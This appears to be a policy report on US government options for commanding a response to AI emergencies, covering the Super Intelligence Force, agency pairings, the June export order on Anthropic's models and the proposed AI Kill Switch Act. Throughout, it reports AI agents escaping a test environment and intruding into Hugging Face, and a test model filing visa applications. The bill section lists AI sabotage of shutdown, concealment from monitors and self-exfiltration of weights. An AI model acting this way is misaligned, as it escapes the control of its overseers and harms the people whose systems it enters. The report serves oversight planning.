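The order also created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The White House launched it in mid-July as a coordination group between AI developers and companies that provide essential services. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that it included developers of open models but did not say which, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The story ran on July 15, two days after the last action by OpenAI's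 agents inside Hugging Face. The group could be very useful in a long wave of attacks because it connects the people who find flaws with those who must fix them. But its stated job is sharing information about vulnerabilities, which is different work from tracking down an escaped agent.

Military and intelligence uses of AI come under a separate memorandum, NSPM-11, which Trump also signed in June. The White House's fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* describes plans for high-security computing facilities and a reserve of outside experts, both of which an emergency command would want. It also describes a rule that could hinder a response, which requires departments to ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that American forces depend on. A developer that discovered such a model was misbehaving might have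 to ask the Pentagon before switching it off for the military. A command that included the Defense Department could presumably get an answer faster than one that did not.

The National Cyber Incident Response Plan is the closest thing the government has to instructions for an emergency. It dates from 2016, and CISA released a draft update in December 2024, as Matthews explains in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*. Under the draft, officials would rate incidents from level 0 ("white"), for an unconfirmed or insignificant event, to level 5 ("black"), for an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or American lives. In a major incident, a Cyber Unified Coordination Group would bring the agencies together. The FBI would lead the investigation, CISA would give the victims technical help, and intelligence officials would analyze the threat.

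These roles suit an attack by people, with or without AI. They would have partly worked at Hugging Face, since CISA could have helped the company while the FBI looked for the culprit. But none of the three roles involves understanding a misbehaving model and working out with its developer how to stop it. Agencies in a coordination group also still answer to their own bosses, while Warp Speed's staff answered to Slaoui and Perna.

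### Who tests the models?

White House officials have disagreed for much of 2026 about which agency should do the work CAISI was set up to do. On May 5, CAISI announced new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. A few days later it deleted the announcement at the White House's request because of a conflict with the order Trump was planning to sign, sources told Gold. The White House also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of interagency meetings.

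Some officials wanted to route testing through the NSA, which already worked with CAISI. Others objected that only CAISI had the right staff, and that the NSA's rules for sensitive information would complicate the job. There was talk of moving CAISI to another department or into the White House. Administration officials defend involving several agencies by pointing out that AI affects so many industries, but an expert close to the discussions called the result "somewhat of a mess".

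By October the White House seemed to be winning. It planned to bring in three senior CAISI officials to work under Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing a report by The Information. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the center. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center had also stopped publishing its findings. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry; others hope that being closer to the president will bring CAISI more attention and money.

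An emergency command would benefit from having few layers between it and the president, as Warp Speed did. But an AI command would also need a counterpart to the FDA that could judge whether a model was safe to switch back on, without pressure from the people running the response. CAISI is the obvious candidate for that job, but it is also the obvious source of experts for the command, and its staff of 30 would struggle to do both.

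The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises the related objection that, under the executive order, the NSA's director has a leading role in setting the standard for covered models and also decides which models meet it. Nobody outside can catch mistakes. The federation suggests using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, while government agencies make the final decision. These centers have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't take the developers' money. But they depend on contracts from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they are less independent of the NSA than of the companies.

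Despite all this, the agencies' staff have worked together. On October 20 the NSA, CAISI, CISA and others issued ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents take significant actions outside the user's intent. The NSA (2026) recommends the guidance particularly for training and testing, the stage at which OpenAI's agents escaped. Agreeing on who gives orders is much harder, but officials from three departments now at least share a description of the problem.

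### Four pairings compared

The table rates four possible pairings. Except for the entries on legal power, these are rough judgments.

| | Commerce with the NSA and Cyber Command | Energy with Defense | Homeland Security with Commerce and national intelligence | Energy with Commerce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Good, but few model testers | Many scientists, less contact with developers | Few model testers, good on foreign threats | Best |
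| Operational reach | Strong in networks, especially abroad | Strong | Strong with victims at home | Weak |
| Legal power over developers now | Export controls | Little beyond contracts | Export controls | Export controls |
| Developers' trust | High for CAISI, mixed for the military | Doubtful | Fair | Probably highest |
| Civilian control | Shared | Shared | Yes | Yes |

Pairing Commerce with the NSA and Cyber Command looks most like the 2020 arrangement. CAISI's testers know the models and the companies, and the military side has people who can track an intruder through a network at any hour. In a case like the Hugging Face incident, testers could ask the developer what its model was capable of while the NSA looked for other systems the agents had entered. The two sides have already worked together. But the NSA's secrecy would cause some difficulty, because most engineers at a victim company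 have no security clearance and would need to see the evidence within hours. This pairing also lacks anyone whose normal job is helping hospitals and water companies, so it would have to borrow staff from CISA.

Pairing Energy with Defense would appeal to people who favor the Manhattan Project comparison, because today's nuclear weapons laboratories descend from that project. The pairing would work best if the government needed to study a dangerous model's weights in isolation, for instance to learn what a thief could do with them. But neither department has a center with testing agreements like CAISI's, and both would handle much of the work in secret.

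The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S.2938), a U.S. Senate bill from Hawley and Blumenthal, would make the Energy Department a much stronger partner. Within 90 days of enactment, the department would have to set up a testing program for any system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A company that refused could not release its model, and the fine would be at least $1 million a day.

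S.2938 would mostly produce information. Energy Department staff would test models against skilled attackers, develop containment protocols to recommend, and send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. They would also draw up options, possibly including nationalization, for preventing or managing superintelligence. A future commander would then have test results, copies of the weights and a plan to start from. But the bill gives no one the power to order a developer to stop running a model, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

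The bill's prospects are uncertain. In September 2026 the two senators, a Republican and a Democrat, cited the escaped agents in pressing congressional leaders for a vote (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation and signaled that the House would not act before the election. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". Congress sometimes passes big bipartisan laws after a crisis, as Solender notes, but an emergency command would need the powers before the crisis.

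Pairing Homeland Security with Commerce and national intelligence would suit the hacking wave that began in September. CISA could get fixes to the victims, intelligence analysts could trace the attackers, and CAISI could work out which models the attackers were using. FEMA could help if services that people rely on began to fail. The incident response plan already gives CISA and the intelligence agencies their roles, so they would have less to negotiate. This pairing looks weaker against a fast loss of control, because CISA mostly advises and a commander would have to mobilize three organizations at once.

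A bill introduced in the House in July would give Homeland Security the authority to order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. Companies that refused would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. CISA would write the rules on which models and incidents are covered, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). If Congress passed the bill, Homeland Security would have to be in any joint command.

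Of the possible pairs, Energy and Commerce would be the best at understanding a model. NIST already takes part in the Genesis Mission, and the Federation of American Scientists suggests that CAISI borrow classified computing from the laboratories until it has its own. The companies might well prefer this pairing, since it would keep testing at the civilian agency they already know and keep the military out of the command. But these departments would be the worst at tracking down a model, because neither has teams that defend other people's networks. Together they would make a good permanent testing program that the command could call on for help.

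A pairing that includes both CAISI and the NSA seems best for loss of control, the emergency that existing plans cover worst. But an epidemic of a pathogen designed with AI's help would require HHS, which is in none of the four pairings. In that case, the government would probably do better to reassemble the 2020 pairing of HHS and the Defense Department.

### Should the military lead?

Having the military lead would have some advantages. It keeps planners and operators on duty at all hours, it can buy quickly on a large scale, and Cyber Command can act against computers abroad if a foreign government is responsible. The military is also a large customer of the AI industry and already has contracts and contacts with much of it. In May 2026, according to the White House fact sheet, the Defense Department announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks.

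The best argument against military leadership comes from the Pentagon's dealings with Anthropic. Early in 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to remove the guardrails that kept its models out of autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A federal court later ordered the designation removed, though a related case was still pending when Gold wrote. Anthropic kept working closely with the White House during the court battle, which suggests that the dispute damaged its relations with the Pentagon but not with the government as a whole. Still, an Anthropic engineer who found something alarming might hesitate to call an office run by the department that had tried to punish the company.

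The Defense Department would also have a conflict of interest. It is under orders to adopt the newest models quickly and to keep anyone from switching them off without approval, and in an emergency its forces might be relying on the model that had to be shut down. Most of the victims would be civilians. Federal law generally keeps the armed forces out of domestic law enforcement, so police or another civilian agency would probably have to deliver and enforce an order at a data center in Virginia.

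Perna ran Warp Speed jointly with Slaoui, a civilian, so it was not under military leadership. An AI command could copy that fairly closely, with a civilian in charge who has the developers' confidence, a senior Cyber Command officer running operations, and a separate body deciding when a model can return to use. The civilian would be the hardest to find. Gold's expert said that even CAISI's director would have to be technical, politically savvy and well known enough to attract the right staff, and CAISI has gone months without a director.

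## Is the Super Intelligence Force already such a command?

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a White House AI task force, on October 4, 2026, a few days after six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord with the administration. Its chair has experience getting agencies to work together. The task force also has direct access to the president and a senior Pentagon official among its leaders, so it could become the start of a joint command. So far, though, it has coordinated policy, and the White House has not announced any money, staff or emergency powers for it.

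### Who runs it

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. Its three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition regulator; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, a Silicon Valley veteran who directs the Office of Personnel Management, roughly the government's human resources department. They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members. None of the four leaders comes from Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security, which have much of the government's relevant expertise.

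Trump told the task force to coordinate federal work "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and to protect Americans' interests. It is also supposed to prevent "overregulation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). The same task force therefore has to help the industry move fast and decide when its products are too dangerous, a decision that Warp Speed left to the FDA.

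Its members also disagree about how much oversight AI needs. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Bessent and Wiles have worked behind the scenes for some oversight, while Michael and the investor David Sacks worry that new rules would slow development or reduce competition. A policy body can tolerate this disagreement and perhaps even benefit from it. During an emergency, however, the disagreement could delay a decision to take a model offline until someone reached the president.

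### What it has done so far

The task force first acted within about a day of Anthropic telling the State Department that a test model had filed visa applications. It told developers to report such incidents immediately and repair any harm. The four leaders wrote that late notice, inadequate fixes and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but they named no penalty. Semafor's Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, still called the demand a rare attempt by this administration to exert more power over AI companies.

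Even the strictest reporting rule would have saved little time in the case that prompted the demand, because Anthropic reported the visa applications no more than a couple of weeks after finding them. Most of the delay came before that discovery.

On October 15 the task force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter. That started a 120-day period that ends around February 12, 2027. The members also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk in three areas. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists these as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". They correspond fairly well to AI-assisted hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The members did not take up any new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Bloomberg cited.

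The leaders then divided the work between a working group on the accord, run by Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and three subcommittees. One subcommittee works with the companies that run critical infrastructure, another deals with incident reporting and response, and the third deals with law enforcement, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

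Michael got the most important job for an emergency, building a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safety restrictions). *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) argues that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from a shared factual record. July's events support this, since Hugging Face and OpenAI each had half the evidence for a week. But the administration hasn't announced who would read the reports at night or decide which ones matter.

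Some basic questions were still open in November. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarizes a meeting the agency held in May with more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. Its list of future work includes updating the government's guidelines on responding to computer security incidents and clarifying the responsibilities of the companies that develop AI models, the companies that deploy them and the people who use them. An emergency plan would be hard to write without settling those responsibilities.

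### Should companies that report incidents get legal relief?

The task force met again on November 12 and discussed AI-powered cyberattacks. Michael described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents. Members also considered how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences, according to a Reuters story carried by The Express Tribune, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). According to EconoTimes, Reuters described possible approaches, and the task force had not adopted a rule or created a new legal protection.

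Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* goes further, reporting that the task force advised agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and perhaps longer, because the old standards for taking action might discourage companies from sharing information. The 12-month figure may be unreliable, since Emergent is a software vendor and its article dates the meeting to November 14, two days after it took place. A policy update from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which Newsroom America listed on November 23, also refers to task force recommendations on cyberattack liability, so the task force probably did give some advice of this kind.

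The two accounts also differ on who would get the relief. Emergent says it would go to AI companies, and therefore describes a reversal of October's threats. Reuters says it would go to infrastructure companies, which are more likely to be the victims. The Reuters version seems more sensible, because the task force could press developers to report what their models had done while assuring hospitals and banks that they would not be fined for asking for help. Relief for developers might bring in more reports, but it would also weaken one of the few threats the government has made.

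In either case, the advice offers limited protection, because an agency can hold back its own enforcement but can't stop a customer or a state attorney general from suing. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives stronger protection to companies that share certain information about threats with each other or with the government, but it expires on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it. If it lapses during a wave of AI-assisted hacking, companies could lose more legal protection than the task force can give them.

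Ferguson's position creates another difficulty because the FTC is conducting its own investigation into AI safety (Gold, 2026, *FTC advancing on its AI safety probe*). Ferguson and Michael are vice chairs of the same task force, so a developer's lawyers would want to know whether anything the company sent to Michael could reach the FTC's investigators. The administration could solve this with a written rule on who may see the reports and for what purpose.

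The latest meeting, on December 3, was with the six companies that signed the accord. They agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and publish a plan for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, they are to set minimum internal standards, and they will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance. These promises are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The task force may therefore have to make its February recommendations before the auditors have any findings.

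### How it compares with Warp Speed

The table compares the two bodies. "None announced" means that the White House has not made anything public.

| | Operation Warp Speed | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Develop, make and deliver vaccines | Coordinate federal AI policy, report on risks and opportunities |
| Budget | About $13 billion committed by the end of 2020 | None announced |
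| Staff | Teams from two departments, including one for each vaccine | None of its own announced |
| Contracting power | Both departments signed contracts, often through faster procedures | None of its own announced |
| Operational arm | Military planners, logistics staff and engineers | None announced |
| Deadline | First doses by January 2021 | Recommendations by about February 12, 2027 |
| Leadership | Slaoui and Perna, under two department secretaries | Clayton and three vice chairs |

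The task force has a tighter deadline than Warp Speed did, but it only has to deliver advice. If the government had set up Warp Speed on the same terms in May 2020, the program would have delivered only recommendations about vaccines in mid-September.

Its members could bring some resources, but Michael is responsible for the Pentagon's research and engineering and does not command the people who could track an intruder through a network. Cairncross's office is more directly involved in the task force's work, but it is small. Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes an office with only a few dozen staff that had recently lost some of its AI specialists. The office was also helping to carry out most of the June executive order.

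The table's leadership comparison is a little unfair to the task force, because Slaoui and Perna shared the job too. But they had only one program to run, whereas Clayton, Ferguson, Michael and Kupor all have other demanding jobs. Clayton's is mostly coordination, since most of the spy agencies belong to other departments, and Curi reports that officials expect Clayton to bring the same cohesion to AI policy. Skill at coordination is valuable in a chair, but it doesn't give Clayton the authority to deploy Cyber Command or CISA.

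The task force is as close to the president as Warp Speed was, which would help settle disputes between departments quickly in an emergency. It also has the attention of the companies, whose executives have spent the autumn negotiating with Clayton and would presumably respond to the task force even at a weekend.

### Coordinating policy and commanding a response

A body that coordinates policy can take several weeks to get agencies to agree on what each will do, and the agencies then carry out the work under their own bosses. A body that commands a response has to decide what to do before the facts are clear, and people who usually work for someone else have to act on the decision at once. The task force's three publicly reported official meetings were three or four weeks apart, while the whole Hugging Face intrusion took four and a half days.

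The leaders could talk to each other between meetings. Suppose the task force had existed in July and Hugging Face had reported the break-in on the 13th. Clayton could have asked the big developers to check whether any of their tests had gone wrong, and they would probably have wanted to help. But if a developer had refused, or the Pentagon had wanted to keep using a model that Commerce wanted to stop, Clayton could only have taken the problem to the president.

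The meeting on December 3 included something closer to emergency work. AI companies had recently made discoveries about cryptography, the methods that keep data and communications secret. Officials and the six companies repeated the government's assessment that these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The public would want a joint statement like this in a real emergency, so it helps that the task force can get one from rival companies. But if the discoveries had posed such a threat, the task force would have needed much more than a statement, because someone would have had to get banks and government agencies to replace their encryption.

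### The argument over keeping it light

Kupor thinks the worst thing the government could do is write rules that assume what it knows about AI today will stay true, and then discover their unintended effects. The task force's leaders would rather have the companies police themselves, with some outside pressure. Kupor and other officials told Curi that outside audits and direct reports to company boards rival traditional regulation because their consequences under securities law are so serious. Presumably this is because directors who ignore an auditor's warning, or hide it from investors, risk being sued. The threat of lawsuits may be growing, since Anthropic filed in October to sell shares to the public.

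The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* gives a more detailed version of self-policing. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the NSA, expects Clayton to let the six companies set up a self-regulatory organization, an industry body that makes and enforces rules for its own members. Clayton oversaw one for stockbrokers as chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Nguyen thinks this can work for AI, but also thinks nobody will trust six companies to define safety and then judge themselves by that definition. The stockbrokers' body has thousands of members and some directors who represent the public. Nguyen would therefore bring in banks, health care companies, public interest groups and government laboratories. Nguyen would also have the task force and the new organization agree on procedures for reporting major incidents.

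The case for a light body is fairly good for permanent regulation but much weaker for emergencies. A list of who is on duty and who calls whom won't become obsolete as a technical standard might, and officials can change it in an afternoon. Securities law also works slowly, through investigations and lawsuits that begin after the damage. Even so, the administration is right to want the companies' cooperation, because their engineers will often be the first people able to stop a misbehaving model. Warp Speed also depended on cooperation, but it paid for it with guaranteed purchases worth billions of dollars. The task force has so far offered the companies little beyond light regulation, which will influence them only if they risk losing it.

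Critics complain that the task force lacks power and that it lacks a plan. The first complaint rests mainly on the companies' record, described in The Express Tribune, of disclosing their agents' escapes late. A demand with no penalty may not change that, especially if companies doubt that this administration would ever impose one. But Anthropic reported to the State Department before the task force demanded anything, which is evidence against the complaint.

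The second complaint seems more urgent and would be easier to fix. Wasinger and Yang asked the task force for a last-resort defense, and it has not announced one. New powers might have to wait for Congress, but by February Clayton's group could write down who leads the response to each kind of emergency, who takes reports at night, and what triggers a call to the president. Kupor has suggested that the task force may recommend that different agencies regulate AI in their own fields. That could suit banks and hospitals, whose regulators already know them, but it would also increase the need for a plan, because an escaped agent could enter a bank's systems and a hospital's at the same time.

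## What could it lawfully order a developer to do?

A joint command would have no legal powers of its own. It could use only those of its member agencies, and Congress usually gives those powers to a named official, such as the president or the commerce secretary. A commander would need that official's signature or a written delegation. Warp Speed had most of the powers it needed, but American law provides far fewer ways to stop a company than to pay it to produce something. The government came closest to ordering a shutdown in June 2026, when it had to use an export law.

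### The June order to Anthropic

Anthropic's Fable 5 was a consumer version of Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, and had safeguards to keep the public from using them. The US and British governments reviewed Fable 5 before launch, according to the think tank CEPA. Then another company told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) explains that the company was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes a similar account that an unnamed official gave Axios.

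At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a license before letting any foreign national use either model. The requirement applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own employees. This was an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for particular exports and takes effect immediately, with no public notice or comment. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. Its less powerful models stayed available.

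The letter gave no details of the security concern. Sacks later said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable, and accused Anthropic of caring more about keeping its product on sale than about safety. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

Anthropic thought the government had misunderstood. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as little more than asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases. It still wanted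 Congress to create such a power for the government, with a process "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Outsiders cannot easily judge how dangerous the bypass was. But neither side described an attack that had already happened, so the shutdown was preventive.

The government backed down in two steps. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let "certain trusted partners", American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure, use Mythos 5. He also allowed Anthropic's foreign employees to work with it again. Fable remained under the original order until June 30, when Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. He wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's commitments included looking for security risks and addressing them proactively, DW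 reported, citing a letter Reuters had seen. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, counts 18 days from the order to Fable's return.

### Does using a model count as exporting it?

Commerce has fairly regularly sent is-informed letters to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, published before the Anthropic letter became public. Such letters normally name a few risky buyers, but this one covered every foreigner in the world, for products that had needed no license the day before. Just Security also criticized the secrecy, which left other developers unsure whether their models had the same problem and would get the same treatment.

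Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Commerce had relied on two provisions, and neither fit well. The first lets Commerce require a license when an export might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. That might justify cutting off users in those countries, but it is hard to see how it justifies cutting off Canadians. The second, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. This seems more promising for an AI command because it doesn't depend on who the customer is, though it still applies only to exports.

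Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* focuses on that limit. Under the export regulations, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. Giving a foreign employee a copy of the weights would probably count as an export. But an ordinary user types a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the code. Commerce decided in 2016 that "potential access" to a technology is not a release.

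Commerce had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and those opinions were still on its website when the law firm Mayer Brown wrote about the order. The firm's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. The House passed the bill in January. Lawmakers would have little need for it if Commerce already had that power.

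The best argument for the government's position involves distillation, in which someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. If foreigners can copy much of a model's ability that way, giving them access is a slow form of release. The Harvard essay questions this argument because engineers can sometimes work backward from a finished program to its source code too, yet the regulations don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

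Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and thinks the framework is at least plausible. Some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology, such as those that help someone build software for cyberattacks. But a ban on all foreign use would make sense only if Anthropic's filters failed to block those answers, which the two sides disputed.

So the order was legally plausible enough that a company obeyed it on a Friday evening, but the government might well have lost in court. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which left a court very little time to settle such a new question.

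### What an export order can and cannot do

Export control would appeal to an emergency commander because it is fast. Commerce wrote to one company and had two models offline worldwide the same night. It didn't need a hearing, a new rule or a declared emergency. *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece in Transformer, called export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had, and it is probably right about both the speed and the lack of accountability.

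However, the order cut off everyone, including people who used the models to defend networks, when Commerce had meant to stop only foreigners. Officials took two weeks to exempt trusted partners, which suggests that they could have written a narrower order at the start. A command could draft several versions of the letter in advance, with a list of hospitals and security companies that should keep their access. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could also publish a general control once it knows which technical features worry it, so that developers would know the threshold beforehand.

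The global shutdown was also partly an accident, because Anthropic didn't know its users' nationalities. If it had, it could have obeyed the letter and kept serving Americans, including any American criminals who had learned the bypass. A commander can't count on the next developer lacking the same information.

More seriously, an export order would do little about a model misbehaving inside its developer's own systems. The June letter did not stop American engineers from running Fable and Mythos. A similar letter to OpenAI in July would have sent its foreign researchers home while its test kept running. Rozenshtein similarly notes that controls on weights could keep out some of the people needed to fix the problem. The same letter would be more useful after an attempted theft, since moving weights abroad is much closer to what export law was designed for, though it would still restrain only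 people who obey it.

The government also explained its order badly. Anthropic's staff had to work out what to fix from conversations with officials and from a report they believed was the basis of the order, though they had no confirmation. A developer can't repair a flaw it doesn't know about, and the people who run hospital computers would want to know whether they are at risk, even if secrecy can be necessary to keep the details from attackers. The letter also set no test for restoring the models. Rasser blames the lack of a trusted process for evaluating such risks and the lack of proportionate remedies, which leave officials with emergency export controls and private pressure.

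### Other powers already in law

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions involving foreign countries or their citizens after declaring a national emergency. A president can do this in a day, and people who deliberately violate the restrictions can face up to 20 years in prison. The Treasury already uses the act to bar some cloud services to Russia. The act would be a reasonable way to stop an American company from renting computing power to a foreign hacking group.

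But the threat must come in substantial part from abroad, which rules out most accidents in a Californian test environment. The Harvard essay adds that the act exempts "informational materials" to protect the free exchange of ideas, and that a model's answers arguably qualify. An existing emergency order on information technology doesn't help much, because the government designed it for risky imports. The essay concludes that this act would have been an even weaker basis for the June order than export law.

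An AI command could use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to get computing power, as Warp Speed used it to get vaccine supplies. If defenders needed thousands of chips to search for flaws in hospital software, the government could place a priority order with a cloud company and, in an emergency, expect an answer within hours. The act's definition of "national defense" includes protecting critical infrastructure, so the emergency would not have to be military.

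The act is much weaker as a way to stop a developer's work. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, and the government might argue, at a stretch, that this includes allocating chips away from a dangerous model. However, the president can use that power to control the civilian market only if the material is scarce and essential to defense, and a developer would reply that the government was trying to close its business, not to obtain its chips. The maximum penalty for refusing an order is also small, a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, although the prison term might still deter executives.

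Two other parts of the act may be more useful. One lets the government demand information from industry. President Biden used it in an October 2023 order that required developers to report on their largest training runs and safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The other part gives competitors some protection from antitrust law when they carry out an emergency plan together under government supervision. That would help if OpenAI and Anthropic had to share what they knew about an escaped agent. Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it. A renewal passed in 2018 extended it to September 30, 2025, so any order after that date depends on whatever extension is in force at the time.

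Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president take over or close communications facilities, and people sometimes call it an internet kill switch. The president need only proclaim a national emergency to use it on radio, but using it on wires, including the cables that connect a data center to the rest of the world, requires a war or a threat of war. No court has decided whether a data center counts as a communications facility. Closing the cables would trap an agent that had not yet escaped, but the model would keep running inside, and the center's other customers, which could include hospitals and banks, would also lose their connection. The power makes sense only as a last resort against an attack by another country.

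CISA can issue binding instructions to civilian agencies that take effect quickly. On Sunday, December 13, 2020, after spies had hidden malicious code in SolarWinds network software, CISA told agencies to disconnect the software by noon the next day. It could presumably order them to disconnect a misbehaving AI model just as fast. The order would not apply to the armed forces or the spy agencies, and the developer could keep the model running for everyone else. The president can go somewhat further as head of the executive branch. In February, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models over a contract dispute (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

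### Could the president simply order a shutdown?

If none of these laws fits, the president would need authority from the Constitution itself, even in an emergency. In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike, and President Truman ordered the commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Truman argued that losing steel production would endanger soldiers. The companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled against the government, six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The majority held that the president needed authority from Congress or the Constitution, and had neither.

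Lawyers today mostly use Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which says a president's power is strongest when he acts with Congress's permission and weakest when he acts against its wishes. The "zone of twilight" in between covers cases where Congress has neither granted nor denied a power, and much then depends on the circumstances. Truman was in the weakest position because in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected letting presidents seize factories in labor disputes.

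An AI shutdown order without a statute would probably fall in the twilight zone. Congress has been considering shutdown bills, and not passing one doesn't mean it has forbidden shutdowns. A judge might also be more forgiving if people were dying and the order lasted two days. But a developer could point to the Remote Access Security Act and the shutdown bills as evidence that Congress believes the president lacks these powers.

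The steel case also shows that courts can be slow to enforce the limit. The final ruling came eight weeks after Truman's order, far too late for an emergency as fast as the Hugging Face intrusion. A judge can suspend an order within hours if the company asks, but a company that obeys first and sues later will get a ruling only after the emergency. In practice, the developer might hesitate more than the president over the lack of a statute. The developer's lawyers would want to know who pays if it cuts off a hospital under an unlawful order.

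### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, would supply such a statute by letting Homeland Security order shutdowns. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23. The secretary of homeland security would act through the director of CISA and would have to consult the commerce secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement.

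The bill covers AI systems whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing at American cloud prices. It applies only if the company offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue. Systems offered only for personal, academic or other noncommercial use are exempt. Within 90 days of enactment, Homeland Security would have to write rules requiring these companies to be able to stop a model from producing answers, end all users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down.

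Four kinds of "covered incident" would allow an emergency order. They are:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

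Examples of the last kind include a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gets hold of its own weights without permission. None of the four counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled setting to find its weaknesses.

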